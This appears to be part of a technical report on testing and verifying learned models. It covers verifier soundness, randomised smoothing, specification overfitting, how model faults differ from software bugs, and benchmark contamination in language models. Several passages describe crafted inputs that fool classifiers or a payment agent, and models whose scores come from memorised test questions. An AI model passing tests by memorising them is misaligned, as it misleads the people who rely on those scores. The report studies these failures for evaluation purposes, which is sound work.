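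One set, SoundnessBench, tests the verifiers themselves. Its designers, again the α,β-CROWN team, built a hard-to-find counterexample into each of its 50 queries, so any reported proof is probably a mistake. CORA reported 18 proofs and NeuralSAT reported 12. The organisers credited all 30 as correct under the exact rule but counted them all as errors with the tolerance. A tolerance can also penalise a correct proof, because a property that holds by less than one millionth will then seem false. This could explain PyRAT's two errors.

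### Rounding

Most verifiers prove statements about networks that compute with exact real numbers, but computers round after every step. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting first and then adding gives 1. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in different orders, so a network can give slightly different outputs on two machines, and a proof that assumes exact arithmetic does not strictly apply to either.

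Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed. Its designers measured the accumulated error regularly and rebuilt the equations when it exceeded one millionth. They state that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness. PyRAT's developers design its bounds to stay valid despite rounding. The organisers' long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that an independent program can check.

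Engineers can guard against rounding errors by requiring a margin. If the correct class must lead by at least 0.01, rounding errors smaller than that cannot overturn the result. Engineers still need to know how large the errors can get on the machine that will run the model. An aircraft computer may use a converted version of the network with lower-precision numbers, so the margin must also cover the effect of the conversion.

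### Proofs by adding noise

Verifiers are hard to apply to large models because they examine a network's internal calculations. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by using only the model's outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved its central guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Developers make many copies of a photograph, add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and run an existing model f on each copy. The smoothed model g returns the class that f gives most often.

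Let p be the probability that f gives the top class to a noisy copy, and suppose p is above one half. Then g's answer stays the same for every alteration whose total length ‖r‖ is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above its average a normal quantity must be to exceed a share p of its values. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

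The formula comes from the worst case. Of all models f that give the top class to 99% of noisy copies, the easiest to attack is one that divides the inputs with a flat boundary. With σ = 0.5, 1% of the copies fall beyond this boundary when it lies 1.16 away from the photograph. If an attacker moves the photograph 0.5 towards the boundary, 91% of the noisy copies still get the top class. The share falls to 63% after a move of 1.0 and to 50% after a move of 1.16. Any other model with the same p also keeps its majority for every move shorter than 1.16.

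Nobody knows p exactly, so developers estimate it from a sample and use a lower confidence limit in the formula. Suppose the model labels 100,000 noisy copies and the confidence level is 99.9%. Even if all the copies get the same label, the limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, so R can be at most 1.91. If only 1,000 copies are used and all get the same label, the limit is 0.9931 and R is 1.23.

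The confidence level limits how often random sampling produces a radius that is too large. If the developers repeated the procedure many times for one photograph, this would happen in at most one run in 1,000. When the radius is correct, no attack within it can change g's answer. If the factory certifies 10,000 photographs this way, it should allow for about ten certificates that overstate the radius.

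The guarantee applies to g, not to f, so the factory would have to use g on the production line and label many noisy copies of every casting's image. The noise also makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and his co-authors certified correct answers for 49% of test pictures against alterations of length up to 0.5. An attacker who spread an alteration of length 0.5 evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels could change each colour value by only a third of a brightness level.

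The factory's contract allows a change of 8 levels in every pixel, which has a length of 12.2 for a picture of that size. To certify this radius with 100,000 samples, the developers would need noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range, and no crack would be visible through it. Smoothing is better suited to defending against an attacker who makes a large change to very few pixels. Changing a single value from black to white, for example, is a change of length 1, which is within the radius of 1.16.

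### One photograph at a time

A proof about 600 photographs covers only those photographs, not the next casting. The factory can use the proved share to estimate the share for new castings, as it does with ordinary accuracy. With 1,000 independent photographs, the Hoeffding margin is again 4.3 percentage points. This estimate is statistical, even though the result for each photograph is proved, and it no longer holds if the new castings come from a different source.

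A model cannot satisfy the local property at every possible input unless it gives the same answer to everything. Otherwise, its classes meet somewhere, and next to that boundary some tiny change to the input alters the answer. Katz and colleagues instead define a global property that limits how much the scores can change when the input changes slightly. To check it, a verifier must analyse two copies of the network at once over the whole range of inputs, and they managed this only for small networks.

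### The property is a stand-in

A proof may be correct but cover the wrong disturbances. One of the competition's sets of queries tests slight movements of a robot's camera. Such movements are realistic, but those in the queries are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tool solved all 100 queries in this set, but we can infer little from this about how the model would handle the jolt when a robot drives over a cable.

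The sentence classifiers show a similar gap. A large language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers reworded the sentence in several ways, found the smallest box containing the resulting lists, and used the verifier to check whether the classifier gives one answer throughout the box. The proof covers the small classifier but not the language model that produces the numbers. A rewording the researchers didn't try may fall outside the box.

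Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues name this problem in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers turn a broad requirement such as robustness into a metric that captures part of it. Specification overfitting occurs when a system scores well on the metric at the expense of the requirement or the task itself. The survey covers 74 papers, published between 2018 and mid-2023, that propose or optimise such metrics. Most of them address the problem to some extent, for instance by reporting more than one metric, but few discuss the role a metric should play in development or state the assumptions behind it.

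A verifier would almost instantly prove that the function that calls every casting "sound" is locally robust around every photograph, even though it misses every crack. Developers can create a less extreme version of this problem when they train a model so that a verifier can handle it. Dolcetti and colleagues cite research in which such training increased the proved accuracy under attack but drastically reduced accuracy on unaltered inputs. A supplier whose contract requires proved robustness would have a reason to accept that loss, so the factory should also require separate accuracy figures for cracked and sound castings, measured on the same model and photographs used in the proof.

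A proof about a model also covers only part of the system that uses it. Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following the networks' advice avoids collisions, which depends on how both aircraft move and how the advice changes over time. They suggested combining their method with earlier work that had analysed a related controller stored as a lookup table. Some verifiers, including CORA, can now analyse a network together with the machine it controls.

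### The case for proving part of it

Supporters of verification accept most of these limits and argue that partial properties are still worth proving. An earlier method for certifying ACAS Xu tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that such tests cannot rule out faulty behaviour between the tested cases. A proof can rule it out for every input that satisfies the proof's precondition. It also remains valid when someone invents a better attack, unlike the scores of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented.

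Failed proofs are also useful. In the ACAS Xu work, they revealed one network that needed retraining and one requirement that was too strict. To write the property down, the engineers had to decide what behavior they wanted before they knew whether the networks would satisfy it.

Verification can be slow, but Dolcetti and colleagues note that developers need to verify a model only once unless they change it. A proof that takes two days may therefore be practical for a part that will fly for years. They would like regulators to require such guarantees for commercial products, but no verifier can currently provide them for large models.

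Industry already has suitable properties to verify for small models. Collins Aerospace contributed the networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, along with three kinds of query. Some require the prediction to stay stable when a few sensor readings change by 5% to 40%, some require it to move in the right direction when a reading shifts, and others require it to stay within a set range under given conditions. Six of the seven tools solved all 62 queries, proving 39 and finding counterexamples to the other 23.

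Such a proof is more useful to a buyer if its precondition describes something that happens in use. An aircraft operator will encounter intruders directly ahead, so it benefits from a proof that the model never outputs "clear of conflict" in that situation. A proof that the model is stable within 0.025 of a particular point is much less useful, unless someone can explain why 0.025 is the right distance and why that point matters.

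## How do these failures differ from defects in conventional software?

When a verifier exposed a fault in one of the ACAS Xu networks, the developers planned to retrain the network, whereas programmers who find a fault in a hand-written collision-avoidance rule usually correct only that rule. Several standards bodies therefore treat model failures as a separate kind of problem that needs its own tests. But conventional programs also fail on crafted inputs, pass inadequate tests and lack complete specifications, so some of the differences may be smaller than they seem.

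### Two attacks on one inspection line

ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of crafted input in clause 8.5.1. The first kind destroys the integrity of a program's execution, as in a buffer overflow, where a program writes more data into an area of memory than the area can hold. The second makes a model compute a wrong answer while the software runs normally. Developers can follow existing security standards to guard against the first kind, since these apply to AI systems as they do to any other software. According to the clause, existing standards and best practice for non-AI systems are not sufficient for the second.

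The castings factory could suffer both attacks. Suppose each casting carries a printed code with a 12-character serial number, and a hand-written program copies the code into memory with room for 16 characters. The next two bytes hold the minimum weight, 4,000 grams. The programmer forgot to make the program check the code's length. A supplier prints a 17-character code that ends in "A". The program writes the "A", stored as the number 65, into the first of the two bytes, and the zero that marks the end of the text into the second. The minimum weight is now 65 grams, and the factory accepts underweight castings until someone restarts the program.

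The same supplier could instead put a sticker on a cracked casting so that model B labels its photograph "sound". Every instruction then still runs as its programmer intended. Siva Kumar and colleagues treat the difference as one of access. An attacker who alters a picture submits it just as a legitimate user would and needs no special privileges, whereas exploiting a buffer overflow breaks the system's technical rules about who may change what.

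### Four obstacles to verification

Clause 9.2 of TR 5469 explains why the usual verification methods do not transfer easily to learned models. The first obstacle is the lack of a specification written in advance, which came up earlier with the crack detector.

The second difference is that developers cannot separate a model's behaviours. In conventional safety software, engineers assign one or more countermeasures to each identified risk and usually design them not to interfere with each other, so they can test each one separately. If the factory's engineers add 500 photographs of oily castings to the training data, they can't be certain how this will affect the model's detection of cracks under oil. It may also affect the detection of cracks in shadow, which they thought they had already dealt with.

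Test coverage is also less informative for a model. Engineers base some software tests on the structure of the problem and others on the structure of the code, and in conventional software the two structures partly match. The weight rule has two cases, above and below 4 kilograms, and the code has a branch for each, so running both branches also tests both cases. No part of a neural network corresponds to "oily casting", and counting active neurons has turned out to be a poor substitute for counting branches.

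The last obstacle is that models seem unpredictable. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (Giray, 2020) reviewed 141 studies and concluded that non-determinism complicates every part of engineering these systems. Clause 9.2.4 more carefully notes that people often call the outputs of AI systems unpredictable or probabilistic although the algorithm itself is deterministic. Training usually involves random choices, so two runs produce different models. But once its parameters are fixed, a classifier like model B normally gives the same answer to the same photograph. It seems unpredictable because nobody can work out its answer without running it.

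### The same five stages for both faults

The requirement that the program violated can be stated in one sentence: the program must reject any serial number that does not have 12 characters. Nobody can write such a sentence to define cracks in terms of pixel brightness. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) describe conventional specifications as deductive because developers state in advance how the software should behave. They describe the specifications of learned models as inductive because these derive from a dataset and a training objective. They ask what a tester can verify against when no explicit specification exists.

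If the factory's contract requires 90% accuracy, the model may mislabel up to 1,000 of 10,000 photographs, so one mislabelled casting does not breach it. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that users tolerate a model's errors as long as their share stays within a statistical limit. By contrast, conventional software has a defect if an overlong code can change the minimum weight, however rarely this happens.

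A tester can look for an overflow in conventional software by entering codes of 11, 12, 13 and 17 characters. A memory checker, which stops a program when it writes outside the permitted area, will report the overflow without needing any information about castings. To find a failure in a model that inspects photographs of castings, the tester has to run an attack that alters a photograph, and someone has to confirm that the result still shows a cracked casting. In a comparison of the two kinds of testing, Zhang and colleagues describe falsely reported bugs as rare in conventional software but prevalent in machine learning, because machine learning testers seldom have a reliable source of correct answers.

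A memory checker identifies the line of code that wrote outside its allotted memory. When a model trained on photographs gives a wrong answer, there is no such line in the model to find, because the answer came from a calculation involving most or all of its parameters, and the same parameters also produce its correct answers. The cause may lie in the photographs, the training program or the software library, and according to Zhang and colleagues, errors in one of these can grow or disappear as they pass through the others.

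Ghamizi and colleagues point out that each failing input has many other failing inputs close to it. Millions of different 17-character codes likewise trigger the overflow, but the programmer can trace them all to the same line and recognize a single fault. Two altered photographs that fool the model have no line in common, so testers cannot easily say whether they have found one fault or two.

A programmer can repair a defect in conventional software by adding a condition, such as one that rejects any code whose length is not 12. To repair a learned model that fails on altered photographs, developers have to add such photographs to the training data and either train the model again from the start or continue training the existing version. Researchers have also tried to identify faulty parameters and change them directly, but retraining is the normal repair.

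After the fix, the programmer runs the overlong codes again, then repeats the older tests to check that the change hasn't broken anything, which software engineers call regression testing. She can also reason from the code. Every 12-character serial number passes the new condition and then goes through the same instructions as before, so the result is unchanged. The model's developers have no equivalent argument. They must repeat the held-out test, the stress tests and the attacks. Any proof of local robustness no longer applies, because it was about the old parameters.

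### Why a repair to a model spreads

Even a very small model shows the problem. Suppose a crack detector measures two things in each photograph, the strength of any visible line and the darkness of the surface, and computes

score = 2 × line + 1 × darkness − 3

The detector labels a casting "cracked" if its score is positive. A cracked casting with a line strength of 1 and a darkness of 0.8 scores 2 + 0.8 − 3 = −0.2, so the detector misses the crack. The developers raise the weight on darkness from 1 to 1.5. The score becomes 2 + 1.2 − 3 = 0.2, and the detector now finds the crack.

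A sound but oily casting has a line strength of 0.5 and a darkness of 1.5. Before the repair, its score was 1 + 1.5 − 3 = −0.5, and the detector correctly accepted it. After the repair, its score is 1 + 2.25 − 3 = 0.25, and the detector wrongly rejects it. The new weight changed the score of every casting whose darkness is not zero. A programmer could avoid this by adding a rule that returns "cracked" for that one photograph, but the rule would not help the detector catch other cracked castings.

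*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls this "entanglement" and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle applies to a model's inputs, its training settings and how its data is selected. Even correcting a mistake can introduce a new fault. If the factory's camera has always made pictures slightly too bright, the model has adapted to that brightness, and a technician who corrects the camera may make the model perform worse.

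Instead of fixing a faulty model, developers may train a second, smaller model to correct its answers. Sculley and colleagues warn that the second model then depends on the first one's mistakes, and that after several such corrections, improving any single model can make the whole system less accurate. They base this on experience with large systems at Google rather than measurement, but other researchers have measured the downsides of retraining.

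### Correct answers lost in an update

A negative flip is an input that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The two are related to accuracy by a simple equation:

change in accuracy = share of positive flips − share of negative flips

If an update raises model B's accuracy from 92% to 93%, it may have corrected the model's answers on 1% of the photographs and introduced no new errors, or corrected 5% and introduced errors on another 4%. The accuracy figures are the same in both cases.

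Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, trained the same network design on ImageNet twice, changing only the random starting values. Both networks reached 78.3% accuracy, but they differed on 10.4% of the pictures. If each network was right on half of those pictures, replacing one with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of all pictures without changing accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet with a far more accurate network introduced new errors on about 3% of pictures.

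In another experiment, they compared ways of training a replacement for a smaller network. The old network had an error rate of 30.24%, except in the last row, where a group of networks with an error rate of 26.07% took its place:

| How the researchers trained the replacement | New error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training from a new random start | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on pictures the old network got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
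| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| A group of networks with averaged outputs | 25.98% | 1.70% |

If the errors of the two ordinary networks were unrelated, the share of negative flips would be 0.6976 × 0.3029, or about 21%. The measured share was 6.44%, so the networks mostly fail on the same pictures, though far from always. Focal distillation penalises the new network for giving scores that differ from the old one's, especially on pictures that the old network classified correctly. It removed almost two-thirds of the negative flips with little loss of accuracy. The group of networks did even better, but it had 187 million parameters instead of 12 million.

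Language models also lose correct answers when they are updated. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the old versions each solved 43 to 125 problems, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those, or at least 8% in every case. On MBPP, a larger set, the losses were more than 5% in every case. These figures exclude answers cut off by the length limit, so truncation does not explain the losses.

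They also tried to predict which answers an update would spoil, using signals such as the new model's confidence and the difference between the two versions' probabilities. No signal worked best for every task or update, but some were informative enough for a trial scheme that sends risky questions back to the old version.

An update can also reduce robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes cases in which the new model still classifies the original input correctly but misclassifies an altered version that the old model classified correctly.

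These figures probably overstate the harm from a small repair. Yan and colleagues trained their replacements from scratch, and a new release of a language model usually includes many changes. A model would probably lose fewer correct answers if developers briefly continued training it on a few hundred new photographs. Unlike the programmer who added the length check, they would still have to measure the loss.

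### Crafted inputs in ordinary programs

Conventional software also fails on strange inputs. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1990) fed random characters to nearly 90 standard programs and crashed between a quarter and a third of those they tried, depending on the version of the operating system. Their technique became known as fuzzing. Many modern fuzzers change an input slightly, keep the change if it makes the program run code that earlier inputs did not reach, and then change the result again. Projected gradient descent also improves an input step by step using feedback from the program under attack, but it uses the loss instead of code coverage.

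Conventional programs can also give wrong answers without crashing. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random but valid programs and ran each through several compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. If the translated versions behaved differently, at least one compiler had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently mistranslated some valid program.

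Conventional software can also give a wrong answer while running as written. The factory's supplier could pour sand into a hollow in an underweight casting until it weighs 4.1 kilograms, and the weight rule would accept it with every line of code running correctly. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on an expert workshop, participants similarly note that people have been evading algorithm-based spam filters for decades. The distinction in clause 8.5.1 is therefore between two kinds of failure, not between software and models, because a hand-written rule can fail in either way.

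The failures still differ in how common the harmful inputs are. The study that named adversarial examples found one very close to every picture tested. By contrast, the weight rule changes its answer only at 4,000 grams, so a small change in weight can cause an error only for castings near that limit. An engineer can find the limit by reading the code.

### Programs that overfit their tests

Overfitting also occurs in ordinary source code. Automatic program repair tools try many changes to a faulty program and keep one that makes it pass every test in a given set. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) evaluated two such tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, on 998 bugs in small programs written by students. Each task had two independent sets of tests, one for the repair and one to check the result.

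The repaired programs passed the tests used to repair them, but the repair tools were unlikely to increase the share of independent tests that a program passed. When a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was as likely to break independent tests as to fix them. Repairs based on more thorough tests were better, much as models trained on more data generalise better. The students overfitted too, and the repair tools did no worse.

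Qi, Long and colleagues found in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness* (2015) that most published repairs from GenProg and two similar tools amounted to deleting part of the program. They then built a tool that could only delete code, and it produced at least as many correct repairs as the older tools. Deleting a function can satisfy weak tests for the same reason that labelling every casting "sound" can satisfy a weak contract.

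Overfitting arises in both conventional software and machine learning when people or programs select code for its score on a limited set of examples. Neural networks are an extreme case because training consists almost entirely of such selection. A programmer who writes a length check, by contrast, usually has a reason besides passing tests to think it is correct.

### Missing specifications, missing answers and rare failures

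Large conventional systems rarely have complete specifications. No document states what a web browser should do with every malformed page, and developers of a weather model know the physical equations but not tomorrow's correct forecast. The test-oracle problem, the lack of a ready source of correct outputs, also predates modern machine learning. Zhang and colleagues take their description of it from Davis and Weyuker, who observed in 1981, writing about conventional software, that nobody would need to write certain programs "if the correct answer were known".

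Much of the difficulty comes from the task. A programmer writing a crack detector by hand would also lack a precise definition of a crack and need people to label the test photographs. Developers tend to use learned models for tasks that nobody can specify, which makes the models look more different from other software than they are.

A change to conventional software can also affect distant parts of the program. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Testing every interaction between such pieces of code can be impossible. Good software design limits these effects by dividing a program into parts that communicate in a few defined ways, but many real programs are not divided this well.

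*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes the strongest case against treating learned models as special. It shows that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that aircraft require, even for ordinary software. By the rule of three, showing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers.

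They also rejected two shortcuts. Statistical models that extrapolate from the falling number of bugs during development still need far too much testing. Running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote helps greatly only if the programs fail independently, which nobody can establish at such low failure rates. Knight and Leveson (1986) had already tested independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, running 27 versions of one program, each by a different programmer, on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would allow. A vote among separately trained networks has the same problem, because adversarial examples can transfer between them.

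The National Academies' contrast between failure rates below 10⁻⁹ and a 5% error rate on ImageNet needs care, because engineers did not demonstrate the lower figure by running software and counting its failures. They rely on written requirements, code reviews, design rules and sometimes mathematical proof. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a C compiler whose developers had proved much of it correct against a formal definition of the language. After about six years of computer time, they had found no wrong translations in the version then under development, although earlier tests had exposed bugs in parts that the proof did not cover.

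So testing is not enough for either kind of software, but conventional software offers more evidence besides test results. As a partial remedy, Kroll and Berzins suggest limiting what the system may do and showing that any behaviour within those limits is safe. The factory could do this by sending every casting for brake parts to a human inspector, whatever the model's answer. But such guarantees depend on assumptions that are also hard to check, such as that the inspector stays alert after 2,000 sound castings.

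### Can ordinary security processes cope?

In July 2022, CSET and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center asked a group of experts whether companies could handle weaknesses in AI systems through existing cybersecurity processes. According to Musser and colleagues, the participants identified four ways in which these weaknesses differ from traditional software vulnerabilities:

- They usually arise from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, so developers find them hard to predict before training a model.
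- A repair may require expensive retraining, may reduce performance on ordinary inputs, or may be impossible.
- They can be short-lived or local, because some companies retrain constantly or adapt one model separately for many devices. An attack or a repair that works on one version may not work on the next.
- People often disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Someone who wears sunglasses may confuse a face recognition system without intending an attack.

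The participants nevertheless saw no need for separate processes and thought the current ones were probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities. Existing processes include the public list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a system for scoring each entry's severity, and procedures for researchers to report flaws privately to the supplier. The report says in a footnote that its authors do not regard vulnerabilities in deep learning models as "different in kind" from other vulnerabilities.

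That judgement is more about managing vulnerabilities than fixing them. A company can assign an identifier to a model's weakness, rate its severity and inform customers without being able to remove it. The workshop report predicts that companies will more often leave systems with known vulnerabilities in use and concentrate on limiting the damage. It also warns against giving this work to existing security teams without extra training. By 2019, Microsoft was already rating machine-learning vulnerabilities alongside traditional ones, as Siva Kumar and colleagues describe.

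Anti-hacking law applies less clearly to attacks on learned models than to attacks on conventional software. Liability under the main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, often depends on whether an attacker gained unauthorised access, and a supplier who fools a model with a sticker gains none. The participants still advised against creating a new offence, partly because other laws probably cover malicious attacks already and a broad ban could catch legitimate research.

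Their most practical complaint was that companies had no trusted place to share information about attacks. In October 2024 the non-profit MITRE started a scheme for companies to exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a guide to voluntary information sharing about AI incidents and vulnerabilities. NIST proposed in August 2025 to adapt its existing catalogue of security controls to AI systems. These initiatives extend ordinary security practice, as the workshop recommended, but none makes a vulnerable model easier to repair.

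### Differences of kind and of degree

A difference is one of degree if conventional software has the same problem in a milder or rarer form, and one of kind if engineers can do something with conventional code that they cannot do with a large neural network.

| Property | Conventional software | Large neural network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful crafted inputs | Common, often tied to particular lines of code | Close to almost every input, unless training prevents it | Degree |
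| Specification and correct answers | Often incomplete | Usually missing for individual inputs | Degree, and mostly due to the task |
| Very low failure rates | Testing cannot establish them | Testing cannot establish them | None in testing; other evidence is scarcer for networks |
| Overfitting | Occurs when people or tools select code by its test results | A risk in all training | Degree |
| Location of a fault | Usually a line or a few lines | No separate part to point to | Kind |
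| Effect of a repair | Engineers can often limit it and reason about it | May alter any answer, so developers must measure it | Kind |

The last two rows depend on the model being too complicated to read, not on its having learned from data. If the factory used a learned decision tree with ten branches, an engineer could find the branch that misjudges oily castings and change it without affecting the others. Clause 9.3.1 of TR 5469 notes that if people could completely explain a model's behaviour, developers could in theory treat it as the class of AI that existing safety standards already cover. Conversely, an old million-line program that nobody fully understands has some of the same problems as a neural network. Its maintainers may hesitate to change a line in case something else breaks.

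The factory can fix the overflow for all overlong codes by adding one condition. It should expect model B to remain vulnerable to some stickers even after retraining, so it also needs a safeguard outside the model, such as a worker who removes every sticker before the camera takes a picture.

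## How do the two failures appear in language models and agents?

The factory can tell a worker to remove every sticker because it knows what a bare casting looks like, but it has no equivalent rule for text. Suppose it also uses an agent to read suppliers' delivery notes and pay their invoices. An agent is a program in which a language model (a learned model that reads and writes text) chooses actions one after another and sees the result of each. The agent can overfit, and a supplier can fool it with crafted input, but testers can't rely on some of the methods that worked for photographs.

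### What is harder about text

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, throughout a collection of text. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes collections of a trillion tokens, or roughly 750 billion English words, which would take about 5,700 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Developers can search the collection for passages that share a run of words with a test question, but this misses reworded questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model with 13 billion parameters reached the level of GPT-4 after training on reworded test questions.

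Grading is also harder, because a language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways, while the crack detector only answers "sound" or "cracked". The tester needs a grader, which may be a person, another model or a set of programmed checks, and any of these can be wrong.

Text also has no natural measure of distance. A photograph almost certainly still shows the same casting if no pixel changes by more than 8 brightness levels. But adding "not" to "the casting is cracked" reverses its meaning, while "we found a fracture" shares no words with the original and means nearly the same. Testers can instead list the changes they allow, such as different names or an extra sentence. If they let the attacker write anything, they cannot check every possibility, just as they could not check every version of a small picture.

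### Test questions in the training data

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, shared collections of test questions. Overfitting to a benchmark often takes the form of contamination, in which the model gets information about the answers without using the ability being tested. Developers who reuse a test set learn only from its scores, whereas a contaminated model may have trained on the questions themselves.

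A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose a share c of the test questions was in the training data, and the model does as well on them as on the rest of that data. In the notation of the first section, with T and G as error rates, the expected result is:

measured error = c · T + (1 − c) · G

If T is 2%, G is 20% and c is 0.4, the measured error is 12.8%. The developers would report an accuracy of 87.2% for a model that gets 80% of new questions right.

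Angulo and colleagues distinguish five types of contamination by the remedy that each one needs:

| Type | What reaches the model | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question, perhaps reworded or translated | Keep the test private and remove copies from the training data |
| Derivative | The document from which somebody wrote the question | Control the sources, or write questions that combine several of them |
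| Temporal | The outcome of an event that the question asks the model to predict | Ask about events still undecided when training ended |
| Distributional | Many similar questions built on the same pattern | Vary the questions and report the change in score |
| Acquired | The answer, which the model finds during the test | Isolate the test and review the record of each run |

A private test set prevents only the direct type. For example, a hospital could write secret questions based on published case reports, but the model may have read those reports in training.

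### Rebuilt and altered tests

Researchers can measure some of this by writing a new test that matches the old one, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues did so for GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. People solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new ones were probably no harder.

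Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8% lower. Two model families, Phi and Mistral, did worse at almost every size, while the best models of the time lost little accuracy. Models more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems tended to lose more, which suggests that they had memorised some of those problems. Overfitted models could still do arithmetic. For example, Phi-2 lost 6% but solved more than half of the new problems.

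Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was near the high end of the scores on the new versions, as would be expected from contamination. The researchers also stressed how much scores varied between versions, by more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. This variation is weaker evidence than it seems, because luck alone can produce it. If a model had an independent 80% chance of solving each problem, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 problems would typically differ by about 18 points.

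They then added irrelevant details to the problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but two models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such additions cut accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically, but the drop in accuracy doesn't establish this explanation. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that an irrelevant detail also lowered accuracy on graduate economics problems, and that the models rated the altered problems as easier.

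Developers have since replaced the models in both arithmetic studies. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ran a similar test on newer models, using 89 programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE and altered versions with different requirements or starting code:

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
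| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

With four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one, chance could account for about 8 points if all attempts were independent. The rest could be overfitting, but the altered tasks may also be harder. The result is notable because DeepSWE was designed to prevent contamination. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, its tasks were written from scratch and the solutions were never added to the public projects concerned.

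### Models that recite the test

Qin and colleagues also found more direct evidence by giving four base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training) a test question and letting them continue writing after the answer. Some wrote other questions from the same test, with the official answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 80.1% of those in GSM8K. It also copied a spelling mistake from one HumanEval problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

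To estimate how much the scores depended on these questions, the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points.

The adjusted score is a lower limit on ability, not an estimate of it, because it gives no credit for memorised questions that the model may also be able to solve. On GSM8K, the adjustment lowered ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. The 17.2 points all come from the 19.9% of questions ERNIE did not reproduce, so it solved about 86% of those, compared with about 92% of the ones it reproduced. The 86% could still be too high, because some of the questions it did not reproduce may also have been in its training data.

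Contamination matters less to a buyer choosing between models if it raises all their scores equally. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) studied 47 public models and found that it mostly does, with rare exceptions that testers can detect. ERNIE looks like one of them. Equal inflation would still mislead the factory if its contract set a minimum score.

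### Two audits of programming tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports in 12 public software projects. The model receives a report and the code, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) identified two separate problems with the benchmark.

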